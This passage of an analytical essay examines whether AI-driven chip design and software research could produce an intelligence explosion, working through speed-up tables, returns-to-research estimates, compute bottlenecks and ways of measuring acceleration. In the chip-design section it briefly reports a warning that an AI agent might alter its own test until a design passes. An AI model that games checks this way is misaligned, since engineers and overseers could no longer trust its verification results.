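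Architect Labs also had a language model running on Redwood look for ways to improve the chip. The company calls this an early step towards recursive self-improvement, but the model could have looked for the same improvements while running on any other suitable chip. The hardware would be part of an accelerating loop only if running on Redwood helped the model find improvements sooner or more cheaply, and running on the improved chip helped it again.

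### Why faster design saves less time than it seems

In *Between Spark and Silicon*, Wang (2026) uses only hypothetical numbers to work out how AI might shorten a chip project that ends with a tested product.

| Stage | Share of original time | Central speed-up | Optimistic speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and circuit code | 15% | 4 | 8 |
| Verification | 35% | 2 | 4 |
| Integration and physical checks | 20% | 1.25 | 1.75 |
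| Manufacture | 20% | 1.03 | 1.1 |
| Testing the finished chips | 10% | 1.2 | 1.5 |

After adding 3% for the extra work of managing the new process, Wang finds that the whole project becomes 1.47 times as fast in the central case and twice as fast in the optimistic one. If the first three stages took no time, manufacture and testing would still take 30% of the original time, so the project could be at most 3.3 times as fast.

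Companies report much larger gains for single tasks. Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, reports that one demonstration produced checked circuit code up to 50 times as fast. With Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC, it has also sped up the calculation of some masks, the stencils that carry circuit patterns, by 40 to 60 times. These gains do not speed up wafer production in the factory by a similar factor.

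AI could save factory time by catching mistakes before tapeout. In a 2024 industry survey that Wang cites, only 14% of chip projects succeeded with the first version they manufactured, and 75% ran late. Avoiding a second version might save more time than writing the circuit code faster, but this requires a reliable way to evaluate designs. Wang warns that an agent might change its own test until the design passes, and that several agents might all misread the specification in the same way.

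### A singularity in four years

In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described what might happen if AIs did all the work of making chips faster. As Ord explains the model, the speed of chips doubles in the first two years. The AI researchers run on these chips, so they now think twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months for the one after. The total time is

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years,}$$

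at which point computing speed becomes infinite.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the speed doesn't need to double each time. Suppose chips of the $n$-th generation are $n^2$ times as fast as the first. If the first generation takes two years, the next takes half a year and the third about 0.22 years, and infinitely many generations fit into about 3.3 years. If the $n$-th generation is only $n$ times as fast, the generations take 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 years and so on, and the total grows without limit.

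In Solomonoff's model, the first ten doublings make chips about a thousand times as fast and take all but the last 34 hours of the four years. The eleventh doubling has to take 17 hours, including manufacturing the new chips, installing them and moving the researchers onto them.

Suppose instead that manufacture and installation take a fixed six months, while the other 18 months shrink as the researchers speed up. The doublings then take 24, 15, 10.5 and 8.25 months, approaching six. Ten doublings take about eight years instead of four. Speed eventually quadruples every year, which would be dramatic but not a singularity, in line with Ord's theorem. Six months is optimistic, since Jalapeño will take longer than that to go from tapeout to large-scale production.

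Companies can design the next chip while the factory makes the previous one. OpenAI is already working on its second and third generations, so the time between new designs can be shorter than the production delay. But the delay still slows the feedback from better chips to better designs, because nobody can use a chip to design its successor before the chip exists.

Solomonoff's model also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research, but chip progress has needed more and more labour. If each doubling took 1.5 times as much work as the last, while the researchers' speed doubled each time, the singularity would come after eight years instead of four. If each took twice as much work as the last, every doubling would take two years, and if each took more than twice as much, progress would slow down.

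Chip progress has also needed more and more capital. However fast AI researchers think, someone still has to pay for the factories and buy the new chips before those researchers can run on them.

Finally, physical limits would cap speed, though Ord notes that even the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of them. If so, progress could level off at the limit of silicon, and going further would require developing a new technology and the equipment to manufacture it.

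### Better chips and more chips

Gains from better chips and from more chips multiply. Twice as many chips, each 1.5 times as fast, give three times the computing power. New designs take time to have their full effect, because a company doesn't replace all its chips at once. If it replaces a fifth of them with chips that are twice as fast, its computing power rises by only 20%.

Electricity can limit how many chips a company can run. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI is short of data-centre power rather than money or floor space, and that getting a grid connection often takes longer than building the data centre. By their figures, 128 Jalapeño chips and their host computers draw roughly 160 kilowatts, so 100 megawatts could run about 80,000 chips, not counting the power needed for cooling. To get more computing from the same supply, a company needs more energy-efficient chips or software.

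Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops in their 2025 essay *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. AI can improve its software, improve its chip technology, or make more chips, eventually with the help of robots. Chip technology includes manufacturing methods as well as designs. The loops have very different delays and limits.

| Loop | Delay in each round | What finally limits it |
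|---|---|---|
| Software | Seconds for a scaffold; months for a large training run | The best performance that the available chips allow |
| Chip technology | Months to years for a design, then manufacture; decades for a new way of printing the finest patterns | The most computing that physics allows per unit of matter and energy |
| Chip production | Years to build factories and power supplies | The matter and energy within reach |

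The three authors distinguish an explosion driven by software alone from one that also involves better chip technology and one that involves all three loops. The slower loops might therefore sustain an explosion even if software improvements ran out.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) focus on software because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, whereas manufacturing and construction usually delay better hardware by years. But they also cite a model by Davidson and others in which automating hardware and software research fast enough could in principle cause an explosion, even if some tasks remain hard to automate.

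The production loop can sustain long-lasting growth in hardware without an AI redesigning its accelerator. Suppose a chip factory, together with its suppliers and power stations, could build a copy of the whole system every three years. If each copy did the same, the number of chips made each year would grow by 26% a year until energy, materials or customers ran out. A thousandfold increase would take about thirty years, even if the chips never improved.

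### Does it count as self-improvement?

An AI that helps design its own chips still depends on many people and companies. OpenAI needs Broadcom to turn Jalapeño's design into a manufacturable chip, TSMC to make it, another company to supply its memory and Celestica to help build the racks. A definition of self-improvement that excludes all human help would rule this out, but applied strictly, it would also rule out an AI that only rewrites its software while running on chips that people made and maintain.

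A forecast doesn't need to settle the definition, because an AI runs equally fast on a given chip whoever made it. Chips have long helped engineers design better chips, as Chan and colleagues point out, but the share of the work that AI does itself may be new. OpenAI also describes a loop through revenue, in which better infrastructure leads to better products, and sales of those products pay for the next generation of infrastructure.

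Suppliers still matter to a forecast because they make their own decisions. A chip manufacturer can sell its capacity to a competitor, a government can restrict exports, and investors can refuse to fund another plant. A better chip design alone overcomes none of these obstacles. If deliveries of new chips stopped, the two hardware loops could no longer increase an AI company's computing power, but the company could keep improving its software on the chips it already had.

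## Whether better software on fixed chips could be enough

In a software-only explosion, AI systems that do research find better algorithms, training data and code, which make the next generation of AI researchers more capable or cheaper to run on a fixed stock of chips. If this loop is enough for takeoff, a seed AI doesn't have to design new chips.

Existing chips could run a great many AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about $10^{13}$ tokens, or fragments of text, per day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run a workforce of about 20 million, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for uncertainty, compared with the thousands of human researchers that leading AI companies employ. This assumes that AIs as good as expert researchers would need about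 as much computing power to run as today's models.

A workforce of that size might still not cause an explosion. Ideas may get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and more researchers would still have to share the same chips to test their ideas.

### How fast ideas get harder to find

The usual measure of diminishing returns is the returns to research, $r$. If software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles, $r$ is 1, and if it quadruples, $r$ is 2. Suppose AI does all the research, and its workforce grows in proportion to software efficiency. If $r$ is 1.5, doubling the effort makes software 2.8 times as efficient. The workforce grows by the same factor, which is more than the next doubling of effort requires, so progress accelerates. If $r$ is 0.5, doubling the effort makes software only 1.4 times as efficient, and progress slows. In Jones's growth model $r$ equals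 $\lambda/\beta$, so it exceeds 1 exactly when the model's total exponent does.

Eth and Davidson (2025) applied this test to AI in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They compared how quickly software efficiency doubled in several fields with how quickly research input grew, and their estimates of $r$ ranged from 1 to 4. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) had earlier studied computer chess. Davidson and Houlden used computer vision data in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, compared estimates of software progress with the number of published papers, which they used as a proxy for research effort. Tadepalli (2026) collects the results in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

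| Estimate | Field | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but three of the five ranges extend well below it.

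If $r$ stayed near Ho and Whitfill's central values and nothing else got in the way, progress would speed up quickly. Chan and colleagues average the results for three fields and get $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take

$$4.5 \times \frac{1-0.76^9}{1-0.76} \approx 17 \text{ months,}$$

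and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. One oddity is that this $\lambda$ is above 1, the most that Jones's model allows. With $\lambda$ at 1 and the same $r$, a tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months, which is not a big difference. An $r$ below 1 would make a big difference, because progress would then never accelerate at all.

The data behind these estimates are poor. Counting papers on language models misses ideas from other fields. For example, today's language models use residual connections, which owe a lot to work on computer vision. Counting only the staff and chips of AI companies misses academic research. Ho and Whitfill think research outside the companies has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise the estimate of $r$.

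A more worrying error goes the other way. Computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, and some of the progress that these estimates credit to research may have depended on that growth. If so, $r$ would be lower on fixed chips than it was in the past.

### A hundred times the labour on the same chips

Researchers can partly make up for a shortage of computing power by thinking harder. They can choose experiments more carefully, learn more from small ones and drop bad ideas before testing them. Economists describe how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If labour and computing power matter equally at the start, a common formula for total research effort is

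$$F = \left(\tfrac12 K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac12 L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where $K$ is computing power for experiments and $L$ is research labour. Both start at 1, so $F$ does too.

Now suppose that labour grows a hundredfold and the chips stay the same. If $\sigma$ is 2, labour and computing power are substitutes, and

$$F = \left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\sqrt{100}\right)^2 = 5.5^2 \approx 30.$$

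If $\sigma$ is 0.5, they are strong complements, meaning that each is of little use without more of the other. Then

$$F = \frac{1}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac{1}{100}} \approx 1.98.$$

The same hundredfold increase in labour makes research 30 times as effective in one case and not quite twice as effective in the other.

| *σ* | Effort with 100 times the labour | With a million times the labour | Ceiling |
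|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | None |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.83 | 6 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Whenever $\sigma$ is below 1, there is a limit to how much extra labour can help, but the limit may be high. Tom Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a case like the one with $\sigma$ at 0.83, in which unlimited superintelligent AIs would speed up software progress about thirtyfold. At that pace, a decade of progress would take about four months.

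The compute ceiling limits research effort, not ability. Once effort stops growing, ability keeps rising at an ever lower percentage rate, as it does in Jones's model with a fixed number of researchers. A compute bottleneck can therefore end an acceleration without preventing a takeoff, if the acceleration has already produced most of the gain in ability that a takeoff requires.

Lasting acceleration requires stricter conditions, which Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* for an AI that can fully replace human researchers. If $\sigma$ is above 1, $r$ must exceed 1, as before. If $\sigma$ is exactly 1, $r$ multiplied by labour's share of research must exceed 1. If $\sigma$ is below 1, ideas would have to get easier to find as research advances, and then an unchanging team of humans could cause an explosion without any AI researchers.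 Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

Takeoff is already difficult in the middle case. From OpenAI's spending, Ho and Whitfill guess that computing power accounts for about two thirds of research input and labour for the other third. That reduces their estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63, and their other estimates also fall below 1.

### Four AI companies, two answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ from how AI companies responded to prices. If wages double relative to the price of computing, a company that minimises its costs will use four times as much computing power per researcher when $\sigma$ is 2, but only 41% more when $\sigma$ is 0.5. Their data are 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Staff numbers came from a business database, computing prices from GPU rental rates, and wages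 from company accounts where possible and otherwise from job adverts and salary websites.

The baseline version measures computing power in raw operations and gives a $\sigma$ of 2.58, which makes labour and computing power strong substitutes. At that value, a hundred times the labour would produce about 35 times the effort. The other version measures computing power by how many experiments it could run at the size of the company's largest models, and gives a $\sigma$ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $\sigma$ were zero, extra labour alone would achieve nothing.

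The two versions disagree because computing got cheaper while the largest models got bigger. If the price of an operation falls to a tenth of what it was, but a full-size training run needs a hundred times as many operations, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. If we measure computing in operations, the companies bought far more of it as its price fell, as they would if it could replace researchers. If we measure it in full-size experiments, its price rose and the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as they would if they couldn't do without it.

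The baseline version has better data, but there is also a case for the version that accounts for the size of training runs. If raw computing power were the right input, accounting for that size shouldn't change the result, but it changes the result completely. Computing power per researcher has also grown enormously without making researchers the only input that matters. This is hard to reconcile with strong complementarity between researchers and raw operations, and easier to reconcile with complementarity between researchers and full-size experiments, whose number has grown much less.

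Neither figure is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing, so they assumed it was always a third as large as training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. A later estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts experiments at 90% of OpenAI's research and training compute that year. A wrong ratio wouldn't matter much if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The assumption also keeps constant the number of full-size experiments a company can run, which is one of the two inputs the second version is supposed to compare. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second version's result in particular could be badly wrong.

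The baseline result also depends on how the price of computing is measured. With a different measure, $\sigma$ drops from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, which makes labour and computing power mild complements rather than substitutes. In the formula with equal weights, the ceiling on effort would then be about 325 times the starting level. That would rule out endless acceleration but leave plenty of room for a takeoff.

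Better software might loosen the bottleneck too. If researchers can predict how a full-size model will behave from experiments a thousandth of the size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. AIs that were better than people at such predictions would in effect have more computing power for research. But these predictions can fail. For example, the forecast that Muon would lose its advantage over AdamW was wrong.

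### Algorithms that needed more computing power

Some algorithms bring large gains only on large computers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations to measure each one's contribution. By their estimates, as Cunningham and colleagues report them, algorithmic progress in the main phase of training cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year at the frontier. Over five years, those rates compound to a factor of about 8 for small models and 98 at the frontier. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, for example, brings large gains at high levels of compute and fairly small ones at low levels.

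This undermines forecasts that treat better algorithms as equivalent to more chips. In the usual model, capability depends on algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, $A \times T$, so either can grow without the other. Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with an extreme alternative,

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T.$$

If $T$ is 100, raising $A$ from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising $A$ further has no effect until the company has more compute. If $T$ then doubles, capability can reach 40,000, because in this scenario more hardware also raises the ceiling on software.

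But past progress may have depended on growing compute because researchers expected compute to grow. A company that will soon have ten times as many chips has little reason to look for algorithms that use its current chips more efficiently. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have strong reason to look for them, and academic researchers with small budgets already do to some extent. Gundlach's result is good evidence against extrapolating past gains to fixed chips, but weaker evidence that large gains on fixed chips are impossible.

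### Is the loop strong enough yet?

In 2026, two attempts to measure the self-improvement loop itself gave results close to the threshold for acceleration, one below it and one roughly at it.

Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Across past models, each additional point has corresponded to roughly 15% more effective compute. The researchers take $r$ to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. With $r$ at 1, research effort has to grow as fast as efficiency to keep progress steady. So for the loop to keep accelerating, each additional point has to make research at least 15% more productive.

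To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 16 points higher. At the start of that period, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is

$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09,$$

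or about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

The 9% is probably too high as an average. It comes from people's impressions of their own productivity, and it covers only human labour. If labour is a third of research input, as Ho and Whitfill guess, a 9% gain in labour productivity raises total research effort by only about 3%.

But an average can hide a rising trend. Suppose that productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4. The average gain would still be 9% per point, but each of the last four points would have raised productivity by 19%. The threshold is also uncertain, and would fall to about 8% if $r$ were 1.89, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, instead of 1. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably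 approaching the threshold.

#### Efficiency and capability

Another weakness of a single measure of progress is that it treats more AIs and better AIs as interchangeable. No number of copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would match a good AI researcher. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. A software-only explosion needs both to improve fast enough.

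If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit research output. Tadepalli uses $\sigma = 0.61$ for substitution between tasks. At that value, unlimited AI labour on half of all tasks would raise research output at most sixfold, and on 90% of tasks the limit is about 370-fold. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same chips have to divide their computing power among them.

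Tadepalli estimated efficiency mainly from the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on a science test, after removing the effect of better hardware. The capability data came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts, and this length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimated that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people. Only 46% of the growth counts towards a software-only explosion, because the rest came from more compute.

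| Returns to research | Baseline | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both at once | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations, so it's the more likely obstacle. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is the share of simulations that met both conditions when the inputs varied across the published evidence, not the probability of an explosion. Nearly half of the uncertainty comes from the rate at which AI is getting cheaper to run, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest gains.

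The model also leaves out compute for experiments, so its results are too optimistic if labour and experiments are strong complements. It may be too pessimistic in other ways, since it assumes that AI never takes over all of research and treats better judgement than any human researcher's only as greater efficiency.

In one small test, the returns to AI labour diminished quickly. METR had agents speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which people have competed. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements at first, but that progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of computing per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% speed-up, and their returns fell much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run on a single task, so it is weak evidence about what later models could do, but it illustrates that buying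 more AI labour doesn't necessarily produce more ideas.

### Testing the bottleneck directly

Since most of these estimates rely on similar historical data, refining the models behind them may not settle much. Ho and Whitfill argue for experiments instead. A company could give researchers different computing budgets at random and measure how much progress each group makes. That would remove a basic problem with the historical data, in which computing power, staff and the size of AI models all grew together. Other experiments could test how often algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones, and how much software progress comes from better data.

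Such experiments would also test the growth model. Economists developed it for whole economies, where research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, while a software-only explosion would multiply research labour many times over in a few years. The model sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so it implies that enough researchers could make almost unlimited progress in five minutes, when in reality they would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

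The most important experiments are also the most expensive, because checking whether an idea works at frontier scale requires a frontier training run. One reader doubted that the proposed experiments would add much to existing machine-learning research, and suggested studying what stops AI from doing particular research tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data or its difficulty in learning on the job. Such studies would help show when AI could replace research labour, but not how much a hundred times the labour could do with the same chips.

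### More chips without a new design

If labour can replace computing power and the returns to research stay above 1 for long enough, a seed AI could take off on the chips it starts with. Changing its hardware would speed up the takeoff but wouldn't be necessary. If labour and experiments are strong complements, a fixed stock of chips limits how fast the software can improve, and more computing power raises that limit.

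In the example with $\sigma$ at 0.5, multiplying labour by 100 raised research effort to only 1.98. Doubling the number of chips as well raises it to 3.92. When $\sigma$ is 2, the same extra chips raise effort from about 30 to 33. Hardware therefore matters most when software alone would stall. But the formula includes only the amount of computing power, so doubling the number of chips has the same effect as doubling their speed.

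People are already supplying those extra chips. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that AI chip production roughly doubles every year. If that continues, an industry that can run 270 million AIs one year can run about 540 million the next, with twice as much computing power for training them. Total computing capacity is growing even faster, at about 3.3 times a year, according to a figure Cunningham and colleagues cite. Tadepalli's baseline for efficiency gains works out at about 2.5 times a year. By these figures, computing power is growing faster than software efficiency.

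This supply depends on money, electricity and public consent. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If chip purchases slowed sharply, whether software can improve on fixed hardware would matter much more. As long as purchases continue, an AI that needs to run more experiments doesn't need to know how to design a GPU, because its developer can order more of the GPUs it already has.

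## How to tell the two apart from what can be observed

A new improvement raises a score whether its gains are about to run out or it will help produce the next improvement, so the two kinds can look the same at first. The difference shows only in what happens afterwards. There are several tests for it, but each can mislead.

### Freezing the inputs

One could test for self-sustaining acceleration by fixing the number of researchers, the stock of chips and the supply of outside data, letting the AI keep working on its own improvement, and measuring how fast it gets better. If the growth rate rises, the acceleration is self-sustaining. If the rate falls, the feedback from self-improvement is weakening, and if progress stops altogether, the earlier gains probably depended on growing inputs.

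No leading company is likely to try this with its main model, since its competitors would keep buying chips. A short trial could also give the wrong answer. Most research groups have a backlog of ideas they haven't had time to test, and an AI could make fast progress on these for a few months and then stall. The opposite error is also possible, because a company that expected more chips will have chosen methods that need them, and progress might dip while the AI learns to manage with fewer.

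The usual substitute is to check afterwards whether the inputs also grew faster when progress sped up. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data. They found a speed-up and were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

That rules out one explanation for the change of pace, but it doesn't show that progress would continue on fixed chips. Suppose an index of ability rises by 10 points a year and later by 19, with extra compute contributing six points a year in both periods. Compute explains none of the acceleration, but freezing the chips would still cut the pace immediately from 19 points to 13. The pace would fall further if the research itself relied on a growing supply of compute.

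### Comparing one generation with the next

Comparing two models gives only one gain, which can't show whether gains are growing. Even three or four models can mislead, because a single jump looks like a change of trend until more data arrive. For example, a hypothetical index rises by 10 points a year until something new happens in the third year.

| What the new thing does | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
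|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 8 points once | 10 | 10 | 18 | 10 | 10 |
| Raises the pace for good | 10 | 10 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Raises the pace further every year | 10 | 10 | 18 | 26 | 34 |

At the end of the third year, the three cases are identical. Only the last could be self-sustaining acceleration, and confirming that would require ruling out growing inputs.

Real data can mix these cases. The research group Epoch AI examined four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence on three that progress since 2023 had sped up rather than followed a single straight line. Two separate lines fitted best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. The reasoning models showed both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. Several other curves fitted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth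 rate.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024, after which the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. AI was doing little of the research at that time, so the pace of progress can nearly double without much recursion. If Epoch AI is right about the cause, the main changes were to the tasks that models trained on and the way a program scored their answers, rather than to the optimiser or the chips.

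The growth of a total can also accelerate when the growth of its parts does not. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes this in the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, but Anthropic's share of the total was rising. If one company starts at 100 and grows 3.5-fold a year while another starts at 10 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold, then 4.9-fold, then 6.4-fold. A chart of the best available AI can bend upwards for the same reason when a company that has always improved quickly overtakes one that has improved more slowly.

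If a new training method saves 30% of the compute on a small model, researchers can also repeat the comparison on models ten and a hundred times as large. If the saving stays at 30%, the gain is a constant factor. If it grows, the method might have changed the scaling exponent. A shrinking saving suggests that the gain will disappear, but it may only be the result of poor tuning of the larger runs, as the comparisons of Muon with AdamW showed.

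### Is the new system better at making the next one?

The most direct test for recursion is to compare the successors that an old model and a new one build. A company could give both models the same research project, chips and deadline. If the new model builds a better successor, the improvement process itself has improved. The project would have to differ from anything in the new model's training, or the test might measure practice at one kind of task. The hyperagent experiment illustrates the method on a small scale. Researchers froze the part of an evolved agent that rewrites agents and gave that part an unfamiliar job.

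Such a comparison requires at least two training runs, so most of the evidence is indirect, and much of it concerns code. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*. At Google DeepMind, AI writes more than 75% of production code, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026).

These shares can't show acceleration, because they can't pass 100% and they count lines instead of results. At Google DeepMind, a person still had to edit about 88% of code changes. The share of changes that staff handed entirely to an agent is more informative, and it rose from 7.5% in April 2026 to 11.9% in September. Even so, a person checked every change before release.

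The volume of code says a little more about speed. In a note from July, METR (2026) asked what an eightfold increase in code would mean for research at Anthropic. If coding used to take a share $\beta$ of a researcher's time and code output rises by a factor $M$, one standard economic model puts the rise in the researcher's total output at

$$M^{\beta} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

when coding took half the time. Every model that METR tried gave a factor above 2. However, the calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If half of the present output were code that nobody would have missed, $M$ would be 4 and the answer would be 2.

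People's own estimates have a similar problem. In a May survey, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately, because people with AI tools take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that they would not otherwise have thought worth doing. Someone can finish five times as many tasks without producing five times as much value for the team.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported with a previous model a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, partly because one person's productivity gain is not the whole company's.

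Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that even an earlier, fourfold figure, taken literally, would mean Anthropic would be just as well off if it lost all AI assistance and its technical staff instead did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The essay calls a gain that large very unlikely.

Still, a large gain in labour and a modest gain in progress can both be real. In the earlier formula for research effort, multiplying labour by 12 raises effort only 1.85-fold if labour and computing power are strong complements ($\sigma = 0.5$), and about 3.5-fold if $\sigma = 1$. So if the 12-fold figure were accurate and progress only doubled, experiments would be the likely bottleneck. If staff overestimate their gains, the comparison is not evidence of a bottleneck.

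A randomised trial should avoid these problems, but such trials have become hard to run. In early 2025, METR found that software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. In its 2026 follow-up, METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who took part, and could not reliably time developers who had several agents working at once (METR, 2026). METR thinks developers probably gain more from AI now, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much.

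### Timing the rounds

Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report generation time, especially for the main phase of training and for reinforcement learning, because it limits how explosive growth can be. Doubling times are easier to find, but they are not a substitute. In an earlier example, ability went from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 in equal rounds. If each round lasts a year, the average doubling time falls from 12 months to 7.6, 4.3 and 2.2 months, even though the loop is no faster and growth can't become singular.

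Release dates are a poor guide too. Generation time runs from when a model starts doing research to when a successor it helped to build takes over that research. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October of 2026. The gaps of a month or two may not be generation times, because the training runs may have overlapped, and a model that finished in September could hardly have helped much with one that was already half trained.

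Google released several Gemini 4 models within a few weeks of one another. According to Xataka, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, said that the gains came largely from investments and bets made six or seven months earlier. Ideas there seem to have taken half a year to reach users, even though new models appeared much more often.

### Why an early curve does not settle it

Suppose one system doubles its ability every year without limit, and another starts growing at the same rate but cannot exceed 100 times its starting ability.

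| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 64 | 39 |
| 8 | 256 | 72 |

If measurements are off by 10%, nobody can tell bounded from unbounded self-improvement for three years, and capability measures are often less precise than that. A ceiling ten times as high would add about three years to that period.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, made this point with real data. METR had fitted an exponential to time horizon, its measure of task length. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to data from the same 15 leading models. Their curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, which implies that progress had already begun to slow. Its average squared error was 27, against 340 for the exponential. They warn that the two errors aren't strictly comparable, because the S-curve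 was fitted to hours and the exponential to their logarithm, and they accept that the data alone can't rule out either shape.

They explain this as two successive S-curves. Larger models and more data raised ability until the gains faded, and then training models to reason raised it again. The abilities multiply, so the total can look exponential while each part is levelling off. On this view, growth lasts as long as breakthroughs keep arriving, as in the earlier sequence of ideas that each double ability once and then add nothing more.

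The exponential and the two-part model gave similar forecasts until about July 2026, so data from early 2026 could not have distinguished them. Later evidence has not favoured an early plateau. Anthropic's benchmark scores have grown faster since October 2025, but they are a different measure. The original measure, METR's benchmark, has also reached a limit. Ord notes that its longest tasks take people 16 hours and that METR advises against using it to estimate longer horizons.

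Better data would not entirely solve the problem, because whether growth is singular depends on the whole future course of the curve. Faster growth over one range can make up for slow growth over another. Ord therefore counts a total elasticity above 1 today as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against it, but neither is proof. He suggests also looking at whether the elasticity is rising and how much shorter the rounds can get.

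### How the measure bends the curve

Even with perfect data, the shape of a growth curve depends on the scale used. Ord's first example is chess's Elo rating, which is a logarithm of playing strength. A gain of 100 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.8, wherever the player starts. A chess program that gains 100 points every year is therefore improving linearly by its rating and exponentially by its odds of winning. The claim that progress in chess programs is "only linear" reflects the choice of scale as much as the programs' improvement.

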